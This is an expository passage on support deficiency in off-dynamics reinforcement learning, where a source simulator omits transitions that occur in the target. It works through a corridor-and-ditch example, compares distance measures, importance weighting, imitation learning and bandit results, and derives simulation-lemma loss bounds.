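# Support deficiency in off-dynamics reinforcement learning: when a source simulator never produces what the target does

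## What it means for a simulator not to cover its target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions by trial and error from the rewards it collects. Trials on a physical robot, a car or a patient are slow and can do harm, so engineers often train the agent in a simulator before using it in the real system. No simulator copies the real system exactly. Some errors only change how often an outcome occurs, as when a wheel slips on one step in fifty in the simulator but one in twenty in reality. Other errors leave outcomes out entirely. If the simulator contains no ice, the wheel never slips, and the agent reaches a frozen road without having practised for it. This kind of omission is called support deficiency, after "support", the statistical term for the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives non-zero probability.

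### Policies, returns and occupancy

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. Its dynamics, P(s'|s,a), give the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

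*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), gives the standard definitions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

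Occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. The expected return is the average reward under ρ divided by (1 − γ). Some papers leave out that division and report the average reward, so with γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 on every step scores 100 in one paper and 1 in another. Under either convention, the dynamics affect a policy's performance only through its occupancy. If two systems have the same rewards and a policy does worse in one, it must spend its time in different places there.

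### Two domains and a corridor

Off-dynamics reinforcement learning involves two decision processes that share states, actions, rewards and a starting distribution but have different dynamics. The source domain is the simulator, with dynamics P_src, and the target domain is the system in which the policy must work, with dynamics P_tar. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as using source experience and a small number of target interactions to obtain a policy that earns high reward in the target. In their experiments, the agent took ten steps in the source for every step in the target.

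The corridor example is about the smallest task in which the source leaves out something that matters. An agent picks one of two routes at the start and walks along it indefinitely, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Each step gives a reward of 1 on the short route and 0.9 on the long route. Each route is a single state, so an ordinary step returns the agent to the same state. In the source, nothing else ever happens, so the short route has a value of 100 and the long route 90, and any competent learning algorithm will choose the short one.

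In the target but not in the simulator, the agent has a 0.05 probability at each step on the short route of slipping into a ditch beside it. Each step in the ditch gives a reward of 0. The agent's two actions, "walk" and "climb", are interchangeable on both routes, but in the ditch "climb" returns the agent to the short route in one step, while "walk" leaves it where it is.

| State and action | Reward | Next state in the source | Next state in the target |
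|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, either action | 1 | Short route | Short route 0.95, ditch 0.05 |
| Long route, either action | 0.9 | Long route | Long route |
| Ditch, climb | 0 | Never arises | Short route |
| Ditch, walk | 0 | Never arises | Ditch |

The source must formally include a rule for what happens in the ditch, because the two domains share the same states, but no run of the simulator ever uses that rule.

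### Full support, and who first dropped it

A source has full support for a target if every transition that is possible in the target is also possible in the source:

P_tar(s'|s,a) > 0 implies P_src(s'|s,a) > 0, for all s, a and s'

Support deficiency means that this condition fails because P_tar is positive and P_src is zero for at least one combination of state, action and next state. In the corridor, a step on the short route ends in the ditch with probability 0.05 in the target and 0 in the source.

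The definition is binary, so a single transition missing from the source counts as much in a state that no sensible policy visits as a thousand do in states that policies visit often. A graded measure is more useful. The natural one is the unsupported mass of a state-action pair, which is the total target probability of next states that the source cannot produce from that pair. It is 0.05 on the short route and 0 on the long one.

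The condition first appeared in this literature as the first numbered equation of the 2020 paper. Eysenbach and colleagues took it from importance sampling, a technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. An outcome that never appears among the samples receives no weight, however common it is under the distribution of interest. They also gave a reason specific to control. Without the condition, the best policy for the target might involve behaviour that is impossible in the source, and it is then unclear how practice in the source could teach it. In the corridor example, an agent that uses the short route in the target sometimes has to climb out of the ditch, which it cannot practise in the source.

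Coverage requires the source to be able to produce every transition that the target can, but not the reverse. A source may contain transitions that the target lacks, such as a passage through a spot where the real building has a wall. The agent may learn to rely on that passage, a problem that the paper's algorithm, DARC, was designed to handle by correcting the source rewards.

One of the paper's tasks violated DARC's assumption. A simulated two-legged runner, the "half cheetah", earned reward for running forwards or backwards, but in the target an obstacle blocked the way backwards, and bouncing off it was possible only there. DARC still succeeded, and the paper presented this as a sign that the method can do well outside its assumption. I would be cautious about that inference, if only because an agent that runs forwards never touches the obstacle, so a good policy can avoid the missing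 transitions.

Four years later Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, dropped the full-support condition and gave the formal definition of its failure stated above. They borrowed the phrase "deficient support" from work on bandits, which are one-step decision problems. They argue that full support is unrealistic because no simulator reproduces every intricacy of the world. A self-driving car, for example, meets new kinds of places, weather and times of day, and only a fraction of what happens to it lies within the simulator's support. They describe their work as the first on policy learning in this setting. In their experiments, DARC lost much of its performance as the overlap between source and target shrank. The paper's printed formula for occupancy omits the factor γ^t, evidently by mistake, since the sum has no finite value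 without it.

### Three gaps that look alike

The 2024 definition applies to individual transitions, so it does not distinguish between two situations that have very different consequences for a trained agent. The same term is often used for a third situation, in which the problem is in the data rather than the simulator.

A transition is missing when the source simulator cannot produce it but reaches the resulting state in other ways. If the source corridor had a loose plank on the long route, for example, the agent would sometimes fall from there into the same ditch. The agent would still overrate the short route, because the source would still lack slips from it. But it would have been in the ditch many times during training and would have learned to climb out.

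A missing state is one that the source never reaches, like the ditch in the corridor as described. The agent has learned nothing about what to do there. If it stores its value estimates in a table, the entries for "walk" and "climb" in the ditch still hold their initial values. If it uses a neural network, the network extrapolates from the two routes, where the choice between the actions made no difference.

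If the target can reach a state that the source cannot, then the source is also missing a transition that the target has. Both domains start from the same distribution, so any target path to such a state begins at a state the source can reach. Somewhere along the path is the first state the source cannot reach. The source can reach the state just before it, so the step between them must have zero probability in the source. A transition can be missing even when no state is, as the loose plank shows.

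A data gap occurs when the simulator can produce a transition but the collected data don't contain it. Suppose engineers add the slip to the simulator, with the correct probability of 0.05, and record 20 steps on the short route. The chance of recording no slip is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 steps it falls to 0.6%. But a recording policy that always takes the long route will never log a slip, however long it runs. Better data collection can close this gap, but it would not help with the original corridor source, which would produce no slip even in a million more steps.

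The distinction matters most in offline work, where the agent learns from fixed datasets and has no simulator to run. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) uses one symbol for a domain's true dynamics and another for the empirical dynamics that its dataset induces. The word "support" is used less consistently. In *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), expanding a limited target support means expanding the set of states that a small target dataset covers, and the difference in dynamics is treated as a separate source of error. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses the word for what the collected source trajectories cover. A method that widens support in this sense may not help when the simulator has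 no ditch.

### How far apart two sets of outcomes are

To measure the mismatch between source and target, researchers need a distance between probability distributions. Three are in common use, and they give very different results for the corridor. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) defines them formally. For two distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes, the definitions reduce to the following.

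The total variation between P and Q is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. For one step on the short route, it is ½(|0.95 − 1| + |0.05 − 0|) = 0.05. Total variation is always at least the unsupported mass, because "the next state is one that the source cannot produce" is an event whose probability is the unsupported mass in the target and zero in the source. In the corridor, the two are equal.

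The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P relative to Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the probability ratio, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that Q rules out, so the order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of the target relative to the source is infinite because the target gives the ditch probability 0.05 and the source gives it zero. The divergence of the source relative to the target is log(1/0.95), or about 0.051 with natural logarithms, because the source always stays on the route, which the target does with probability 0.95.

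So the same omission gives an infinite value in one direction and a small one in the other. Neither value depends on where the missing 5% goes. Both, along with the total variation, would be the same if the ditch were a puddle or a cliff.

Wasserstein distance brings in geometry. It treats the two distributions as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. To turn the source's outcome into the target's, one must carry 5% of the probability from the short route to the ditch, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 times the distance to the ditch. (This is the version known as W1; others raise the distances to a power.)

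Someone has to choose that distance, called the "ground cost", and Zhu and colleagues stress that the usefulness of the whole approach depends on it. If the ditch lies 30 centimetres from the path and the engineer measures in metres, the result is 0.015, which looks harmless. Liu and Liu raise a related objection, that a geometrically large shift can leave the best decision unchanged while a small one can overturn it. Their setting is linear optimization, but the objection also applies here, because the result is 0.015 whether the agent climbs out of the ditch at once or walks in it forever.

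### When every action has exactly one outcome

Many simulators are deterministic, meaning they compute a single next state from a given state and action. Suppose a push sends a block sliding across a table. In the simulator, the block stops after 100 centimetres. The real table is slightly rougher, so the block stops after 98. Each domain gives probability 1 to its own stopping point and 0 to the other's, so the supports do not overlap and the unsupported mass takes its maximum value of 1, even though the stopping points are only two centimetres apart.

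The same happens wherever a change in physics alters the outcome. If both domains are deterministic, full support requires their dynamics to be identical, because the source's only outcome must match the target's. This explains why, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the source dynamics must be "sufficiently stochastic". They suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

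Adding noise can satisfy the formal support condition without solving the practical problem. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one millimetre is added to both stopping points, full support holds because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere on the line. But the real stopping point lies 20 standard deviations from the simulated one, where the source density is e^−200 times its peak, so in practice no run of the simulator will come near it. Noise with a standard deviation of two centimetres would routinely produce such outcomes, but it would also make the simulator much less precise.

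| One step | Total variation | KL, target relative to source | KL, source relative to target | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route in the corridor | 0.05 | Infinite | 0.051 | 0.05 × distance to the ditch |
| Sliding block, no noise | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 2 cm |
| Sliding block, 1 mm noise | Almost exactly 1 | 200 | 200 | 2 cm |

Only the last column behaves the same way in both blocks. Suppose an engineer adjusted the simulated friction until the error shrank from two centimetres to one. With 1 mm of noise, the Wasserstein distance would fall and both KL divergences would drop from 200 to 50, but total variation would barely change. Without noise, only the Wasserstein distance would fall, because total variation would stay at 1 and both KL divergences at infinity until the match was perfect. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision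 Processes* (2025) makes this argument for learned models whose predictions do not overlap with the true outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds that a measure that does not change as the model improves supplies no gradient, so training has no direction in which to adjust the model. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data*, chose Wasserstein distance for the same reason, noting that earlier estimates of the dynamics gap use quantities that can be ill-defined when supports differ.

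For deterministic systems, then, the useful questions are how far apart the outcomes are and how often the policy visits the states where they differ. It is seldom useful to ask whether the supports match. Friction changes the path of a block on the table but not that of a block in free fall. In the corridor, a policy that keeps to the long route never visits the short one, so it earns 90 in both domains, with or without the ditch.

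## How missing support differs from covariate shift

Covariate shift is one of the most studied mismatches between training data and conditions of use. Suppose engineers train a model on town driving to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed, and drivers then use it on motorways. This is covariate shift because the mix of speeds changes but the relation between speed and stopping distance does not. Ice would be a different kind of change, because it alters the stopping distance at any given speed.

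A covariate is an input. For input x and output y, covariate shift means that p_train(x) differs from p_test(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to Shimodaira (2000). The usual remedy, also from Shimodaira, fails when support is missing.

### The weighting identity and the step that needs overlap

A model fitted to town data gives too much importance to low speeds. The remedy is importance sampling, with p_test(x)/p_train(x) as the weight of each training example, so that rare fast cars count for more. Let L(x) be the model's average error at input x. Because p(y|x) is the same in both places, so is L(x), and therefore

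Σ p_test(x) L(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_test(x)/p_train(x)] · L(x)

The left side is the average error in use, which the engineers want to know. They cannot measure it directly from their training data, but they can measure the right side, which is a weighted average over that data.

We get the right side from the left by multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x), which requires overlap. If an input occurs in use but never in training, p_train(x) is zero, so the division is impossible and the input's term on the left has no counterpart on the right. For example, a dataset in which no car exceeds 60 km/h provides no information about driving at 110 km/h, however the engineers weight the data. Covariate shift can therefore involve missing support too, even though its definition doesn't mention it.

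The identity also gives a simple check. Setting L(x) to 1 makes the left side equal 1, so the weights must average 1 over the training data. If the training distribution doesn't cover part of the test distribution, the average falls short of 1 by exactly the test probability of that part.

### Which mismatches weighting can repair

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides distribution shift into four cases according to how the two supports overlap.

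| Training support compared with test support | Does weighting recover the test average? |
|---|---|
| Identical | Yes |
| Wider, covering all of it | Yes; the surplus examples get weight 0 |
| Narrower, lying inside it | No |
| Partly overlapping | No |

They proved that the weighted average equals the true one in the first two cases and is always too low in the other two. The second result assumes that the loss is always positive, so leaving out part of the sum can only reduce it. Their list omits the case where the supports do not overlap, as with the sliding block without noise. The real block never stops at any of the simulated stopping points, so each one gets weight 0 and the weighted average is 0 whatever the data contain.

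An estimate that is too low can still produce a good model. Fang and colleagues illustrated this with points scattered over a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data came only from the two squares on the left, where the top square was red and the bottom one blue. In one version of the task, the squares on the right had the same colours as their neighbours, and a classifier trained with weighting did very well. In the other version, the colours on the right were swapped, and the same method was no better than guessing. The training data and the correct weights were identical in both versions, so the outcome depended entirely on whether the colours in the unseen half happened to match those in the seen half.

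Their repair splits the test distribution into a covered part, with probability α, and an uncovered part. It uses weighted training data for the first and actual test samples for the second:

test average = α × (weighted training average) + (1 − α) × (average over uncovered test samples)

This formula holds only if the weights use the test density rescaled to the covered part. The paper's printed definition uses the unscaled density, which would count α twice, but its algorithm avoids the problem by estimating the weights only from test samples in the covered part. In one experiment, a network had to classify all ten digits as odd or even, but its training images showed only 0 to 3. Two labelled test images per digit were generally enough for the method to beat ordinary weighting, but they had to include the missing digits. In the corridor example, the equivalent would be at least one slip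 recorded in the target.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

In the corridor, an ordinary step on the short route has probability 0.95 in the target and 1 in the source, so every source sample from that route gets a weight of 0.95. The weights average 0.95 instead of 1, and the missing 0.05 is the unsupported mass.

Let f be any function of the next state, such as its value. Its average in the target is 0.95 f(route) + 0.05 f(ditch), but the weighted source data give only 0.95 f(route). More samples do not shrink the missing 0.05 f(ditch). Dividing by the average weight, a common correction when weights do not average 1, does not recover it either. This changes each weight from 0.95 back to 1 and gives f(route), the average in the original simulator, where nobody slips.

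Leaving out the ditch has the same effect as assigning it a value of 0. That value is correct if the agent would walk in the ditch forever. But an agent that climbs out is back on the short route one step later, so the ditch is worth 99% as much as the route for that agent, and the weighted estimate is too low. It is impossible to tell from the source data which case applies.

This bias is easy to confuse with the high variance of importance weighting when overlap is poor but not zero. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weighting can be unstable in finite samples, and cites earlier work linking performance to the overlap and to the tails of the density ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with ratios that have no upper limit. Weighting has trouble in these settings because a few rare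 samples carry enormous weights.

Suppose the simulator did produce the slip, but only once in 10,000 steps. Each simulated slip would then get a weight of 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The weights would average 1, and the estimated slip probability would be correct on average. But a run of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of containing no slip, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is 500/1,000 = 0.5, ten times too high. The standard error after n steps is about 5/√n, so bringing it down to 0.01 takes 250,000 steps, which is a lot but feasible with a fast simulator.

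In the original corridor, by contrast, all the weights are identical and the estimate has no variance, so an engineer checking for erratic weights would see no warning sign. Clipping large weights, a standard treatment for high variance, would have no effect because none of the weights are large.

### When the relation itself changes

Missing support in off-dynamics learning differs from covariate shift in three ways, even when the covariate shift also lacks overlap.

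The first difference is that in off-dynamics learning, the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) change between the source and the target. If the state and action are the input and the next state is the output, covariate shift would mean that the agent visits different states in the target but each action has the same consequences there. On its first step along the short route, an agent is in the same state and takes the same actions in both domains, so weights based on how often each state-action pair occurs would all equal 1 and correct nothing. Only a ratio of transition probabilities reflects the mismatch, and that ratio produced the 0.95 above.

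The agent usually ends up in different states too, but this shift results from the change in dynamics and the agent's choices. By contrast, the speeds of cars on a motorway don't depend on the model that predicts their stopping distances. In the corridor, the policy determines how often the agent meets the ditch. The discounted share of time spent there is zero on the long route, about 5% on the short route if the agent climbs out, and about 83% if it does not. Each change to the policy changes the target distribution, so there is no fixed distribution to weight the data towards.

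The third difference is that one uncovered step can alter every later input. A wrong prediction for one car has no effect on the speed of the next, but a slip puts the agent in a state it has never seen, and where it goes next depends on what it does there. After 14 steps on the short route, an agent is more likely than not to have slipped at least once. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps, which for 100 steps without a slip is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Although only 5% of the probability is missing at each step, more than 99% of 100-step paths in the target contain something that the source cannot produce.

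### Compounding errors under fixed dynamics

Researchers in imitation learning had already encountered errors that lead to further errors. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a program on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each state. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learned policy influences the states it will meet later, which ordinary supervised learning does not allow for. If the policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

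The upper bound grows with the square of T because a learner may keep failing after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers fails on all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, such a learner would fail on about 4.9 steps on average, against an upper bound of 10. A learner that always recovered immediately would fail on 0.1.

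Ross, Gordon and Bagnell later proposed the DAgger algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner runs its own policy, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, up to a constant, where ε is now the error on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If recovery is impossible, u can grow with T, and the extra loss can again grow with T². The 2020 paper showed that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without additional assumptions, even when the learner may interact with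 the system.

Recovery matters in the corridor too, since an agent that has learned to climb out of the ditch can do so in one step. DAgger corrects the shift caused by the learner's policy, but it works because the learner and the expert act in the same system. If training took place in the source, the learner would never fall into the ditch and the expert would never be asked what to do there, so DAgger would not correct the shift caused by the simulator's omission. In the target, the expert could answer "climb" after the first slip.

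### Unsupported actions in offline learning

A second problem with fixed dynamics arises in offline reinforcement learning, when the learned policy selects actions that the dataset does not contain. The value estimates for these actions can be arbitrarily wrong, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick actions whose values it has overestimated.

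In one experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, two agents learned from the same data to control a simulated hopping robot, but only one of them had chosen the actions in those data. The other did much worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that reweighting the data can still give poor estimates if the state-action pairs that the policy favours are absent. They also showed that the error in a pair's value is the difference between the dataset's transition probabilities and the true ones, weighted by value, plus the discounted error at the states that follow, so errors at later states spread to earlier ones.

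Their remedy was to keep the policy close to actions found in the data. In a deterministic system with finitely many states, this can remove the error entirely. An agent that is free to act in the system can also correct the error, because it will try the overvalued action and learn its true value.

In the corridor, the agent has no unsupported action to avoid, because the source data contains ample examples of both actions on the short route. More practice in the simulator would not correct the agent's estimate either, because the simulator never produces a slip.

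Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Beyond OOD State Actions* for datasets that mix source and target experience. They distinguished unfamiliar actions from unfamiliar dynamics, and argued that keeping a policy within the support of the mixed data does not guarantee an accurate value in the target. The dataset can contain a state-action pair whose recorded outcomes come from the source rather than the target.

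### What the bandit results say about dynamics

Missing support takes a simpler form in contextual bandits, where a system sees a context (such as a user's profile), chooses one action (such as a film to recommend), and receives a reward. Companies often want to judge a new policy from the logs of an old one. The usual method is again importance weighting, using the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action. It fails when the old policy never took some of the actions.

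Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, showed that the method in effect counts the reward of every unsupported action as 0. The resulting bias does not shrink, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. The bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that each earn −1. The estimate omits their −0.6 contribution, so the bad policy scores −0.1, the same as the good one.

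They also proved that the average weight and the probability on unsupported actions always add up to 1, as 0.95 and 0.05 do in the corridor. This makes the average weight a practical measure of how much support is missing, because computing it doesn't require listing the unsupported actions.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three responses:

- **Restricting actions** sets the probability of unsupported actions to zero and rescales the rest. This removes the bias, but it can also rule out the best action.
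- **Extrapolating rewards** fills the gap with a guess, which may be the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a regression model. The remaining bias depends on how wrong the guess is.
- **Restricting policies** allows unsupported actions but caps the total probability that a policy may place on them.

They tested these on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, both converted into bandit problems. Restricting actions did poorly, probably because it removed good actions. Regression worked well when its model was accurate, but got worse as they withheld input features from the model. Restricting policies did well throughout, and they recommended it. Two converted datasets are a narrow basis for a general ranking, but restricting policies needs no regression model on any dataset, so an inaccurate one can't affect it.

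Le Pham Van and colleagues observed that this work concerns gaps in the policy's actions, whereas theirs concerns gaps in the transitions. The difference matters for all three responses, because an agent can choose its actions but not the transitions that result.

Restricting actions becomes a much greater sacrifice. An agent can avoid slipping only by giving up the short route altogether, including the 95% of outcomes that the simulator gets right. The same rule would forbid every push of the sliding block, where a small error in friction puts the unsupported mass at 1.

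Extrapolation becomes harder because the missing quantity is now the value of a state rather than a single reward, and that value depends on everything that happens afterwards, including actions the agent has not yet learned. The cautious guess for the ditch is 0, the lowest possible value, which would send the agent down the long route even though the short one is better for an agent that can climb.

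Restricting policies carries over best, at least in principle, since one can limit how much time a policy spends where the unsupported mass is high, but that exposure is hard to measure. In a bandit, the contexts arrive in the same proportions whatever the policy does, and the logs record the old policy's probabilities exactly. In off-dynamics learning, the exposure depends on the policy's occupancy in the target, which depends on the missing transitions. Researchers also have no log of the target's transition probabilities, so they must estimate the density ratio, often with classifiers trained on a small amount of target experience. If that experience includes no slip, they cannot tell from the target data that anything is missing.

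## How uncovered transitions lower the return

The corridor simulator leaves out a single event that has a 5% probability. An agent trained there takes the short route, with an expected return of 100. In the target, its return ranges from 16.8 to 95.3, depending on what it does in the ditch.

### The cost of slipping and the cost of staying down

Let V be the value of the short route in the target and D the value of the ditch. The Bellman equation gives V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.95V + 0.05D). An agent that walks in the ditch never leaves it, so D = 0 and V = 1/(1 − 0.9405) = 16.8. An agent that climbs is back on the route one step later, so D = 0.99V and V = 95.3.

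| Policy | Return in the source | Return in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, climb in the ditch | 100 | 95.3 |
| Short route, walk in the ditch | 100 | 16.8 |
| Long route | 90 | 90 |

On the short route, the slip lowers the return by 4.7 even for an agent that knows all about the ditch. Not knowing how to act in the ditch lowers it by another 78.5. Most of the loss therefore comes from the missing state rather than the missing transition that leads to it. The first two policies score the same in the simulator, so no amount of source training favours the better one.

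### The telescoping lemma

A general identity connects such losses to individual steps. Write J(π) for the expected total discounted return of a policy π. Then

J_tar(π) − J_src(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × E_ρtar [ E_Ptar[V_src(s')] − E_Psrc[V_src(s')] ]

The outer average is over the state-action pairs the policy visits in the target, weighted by occupancy. V_src is the value of the same policy in the source. The bracket is a one-step gap, which measures how much the expected value of the next state changes if that one step follows the target's dynamics and all later steps follow the source's.

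The identity follows from considering an agent that spends its first t steps in the target and all later steps in the source. Its return is J_src when t = 0 and approaches J_tar as t grows. Moving the switch from t to t + 1 changes only one step, which alters the return by γ^(t+1) times the average one-step gap at time t. When these changes are added up, the intermediate returns cancel, leaving only the difference between J_tar and J_src. The weights γ^(t+1) are γ/(1 − γ) times the occupancy weights (1 − γ)γ^t. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same proof for tasks of fixed length, using the Bellman equations of the two systems.

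Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, called this the telescoping lemma and used it to compare a real system with a learned model. Others call it the simulation lemma, and its leading factor depends on how performance is defined. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) uses γ/(1 − γ), which is correct for the total return J, but the factor is γ if performance means the average reward under the occupancy. Le Pham Van and colleagues define performance as the average reward but print γ/(1 − γ). By their definition the walking agent's performance falls by 0.83, while their formula gives 83. Their results make sense as statements about J.

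To check the lemma against the corridor, we need V_src in the ditch, a state the source never reaches. We assume the source's unused rule for the ditch matches the target's.

| | Agent that walks in the ditch | Agent that climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Target occupancy of the short route | 0.168 | 0.953 |
| V_src of the ditch | 0 | 99 |
| One-step gap on the short route | −5 | −0.05 |
| 99 × occupancy × gap | −83.2 | −4.7 |

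Both results agree with the returns above. The unsupported mass is 0.05 for both agents, but the one-step gap is a hundred times larger for the agent that walks, because the gap is 0.05 times the difference in value between the ditch and the route.

Changing the simulator's rule for the ditch, which never ran, would change how much of the loss the lemma assigns to each state, but not the total. Suppose the rule instead returned the agent to the short route whatever action it took. V_src of the ditch would then be 99 for the walking agent too, and that agent's gap on the short route would shrink to −0.05. The rest of the loss would appear in the ditch, where the agent spends 83% of its discounted time at a gap of −1 per step, so the sum would still be −83.2.

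Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the roles of the domains in the lemma. They weight states by their occupancy in the source and measure next states by their value in the target. In the source, the agent spends all its time on the short route, where the gap is 0.05 × (0 − 16.8) = −0.84. Multiplying this by 99 gives −83.2 again. But this version requires the target value of the ditch, which is unknown until the agent has been there.

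### Bounds on the loss

Engineers rarely know the value function at states they have not simulated, so most papers replace it with its largest possible size. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). The one-step gap is Σ (P_tar − P_src) V_src, which is therefore at most Σ |P_tar − P_src| × r_max/(1 − γ), and that sum is twice the total variation. Hence

|J_tar(π) − J_src(π)| ≤ 2γ r_max/(1 − γ)² × E_ρtar [ TV(P_tar, P_src) ]

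Total variation is at least the unsupported mass, so the average unsupported mass limits how small the right-hand side can be. Tuning the probabilities of outcomes the simulator already produces cannot lower the bound past that limit.

In the corridor, the bound is 166 for the walking agent and 943 for the climbing one. Neither is informative, because the return starts at 100 and cannot go below 0. When rewards are never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and the bounds become 83.2 and 472. The walking agent's bound then equals its loss exactly, since a ditch with no exit is the worst place for the missing 5% to go. The climbing agent's bound is still a hundred times its loss. The bound ranks the two agents in the wrong order because it is larger for the climbing agent, which spends more of its time on the short route.

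Computing the average also requires knowing the policy's occupancy in the target. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) avoids this requirement by using the largest total variation at any state-action pair instead. That gives 990 in the corridor, but a single badly simulated state, however remote, would raise the figure to 19,800.

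Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why bounds of this kind are too large. The usual proof counts another 5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total reaches 100% by the twentieth step. They instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is at least 0.95^t after t steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error, their bound for the corridor is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − 0.95γ) = 83.2, compared with 495 from the original simulation lemma.

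They constructed a pair of two-state systems to prove that no smaller bound is possible. One state gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0 and has no exit, and only one of the systems allows a move from the first state to the second. For an agent that walks, these states correspond to the short route and the ditch. They interpret the model error as extra discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of the episode ending at each step, and the slip raises that chance to 5.95%. A slip probability of 1% would cut the walking agent's return to 50.3, and one slip in a thousand steps would cut it to 91. In the worst case, unsupported mass is negligible only if it is small compared with 1 − γ.

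Another common form uses KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and Le Pham Van and colleagues use this to obtain a bound for sources with full support:

|J_tar(π) − J_src(π)| ≤ γ r_max/(1 − γ)² × √( 2 E_ρtar [ KL(P_tar ‖ P_src) ] )

In the corridor, the right-hand side is infinite for any policy that uses the short route, whether the agent climbs or walks, so the inequality is true but doesn't limit the loss. Pinsker's inequality also holds with the two distributions swapped, which gives a bound of about 1,300 for the walking agent.

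Bounds based on distance don't require the predicted and actual next-state distributions to overlap. Luo and colleagues assume that moving the state by one unit changes its value by at most L. For deterministic systems, the loss is then at most γ/(1 − γ) × L times the average distance between predicted and actual next states. With γ = 0.99, if the value of a block's position changes by at most 0.01 per centimetre and every push has an error of two centimetres, the loss is at most 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. The total variation bound for the same error is 19,800.

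Smoothness is a strong assumption, as the corridor shows. With the ditch 30 centimetres from the path, the walking agent's value drops from 100 to 0 over that distance, so L is 333 per metre. Multiplying L by the Wasserstein distance of 0.015 metres gives 5, the correct one-step gap. For the climbing agent, L is only 3.3 per metre and the gap is 0.05. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) states the general principle of choosing a class of functions that contains the value function and taking the largest gap that any function in the class can produce. Limiting the functions' size leads to total variation, and limiting their slope leads to Wasserstein distance, though choosing the slope bound L still requires some knowledge of the ditch.

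### A bound with a separate term for deficient support

Le Pham Van and colleagues wanted a bound that stays finite when support is missing and shows the deficiency separately. Their Proposition 5 divides the next states that are possible in the target into a set S¹, which the source can also produce, and a set S⁰, which it cannot. As printed, it says that the loss is at most the sum of two terms:

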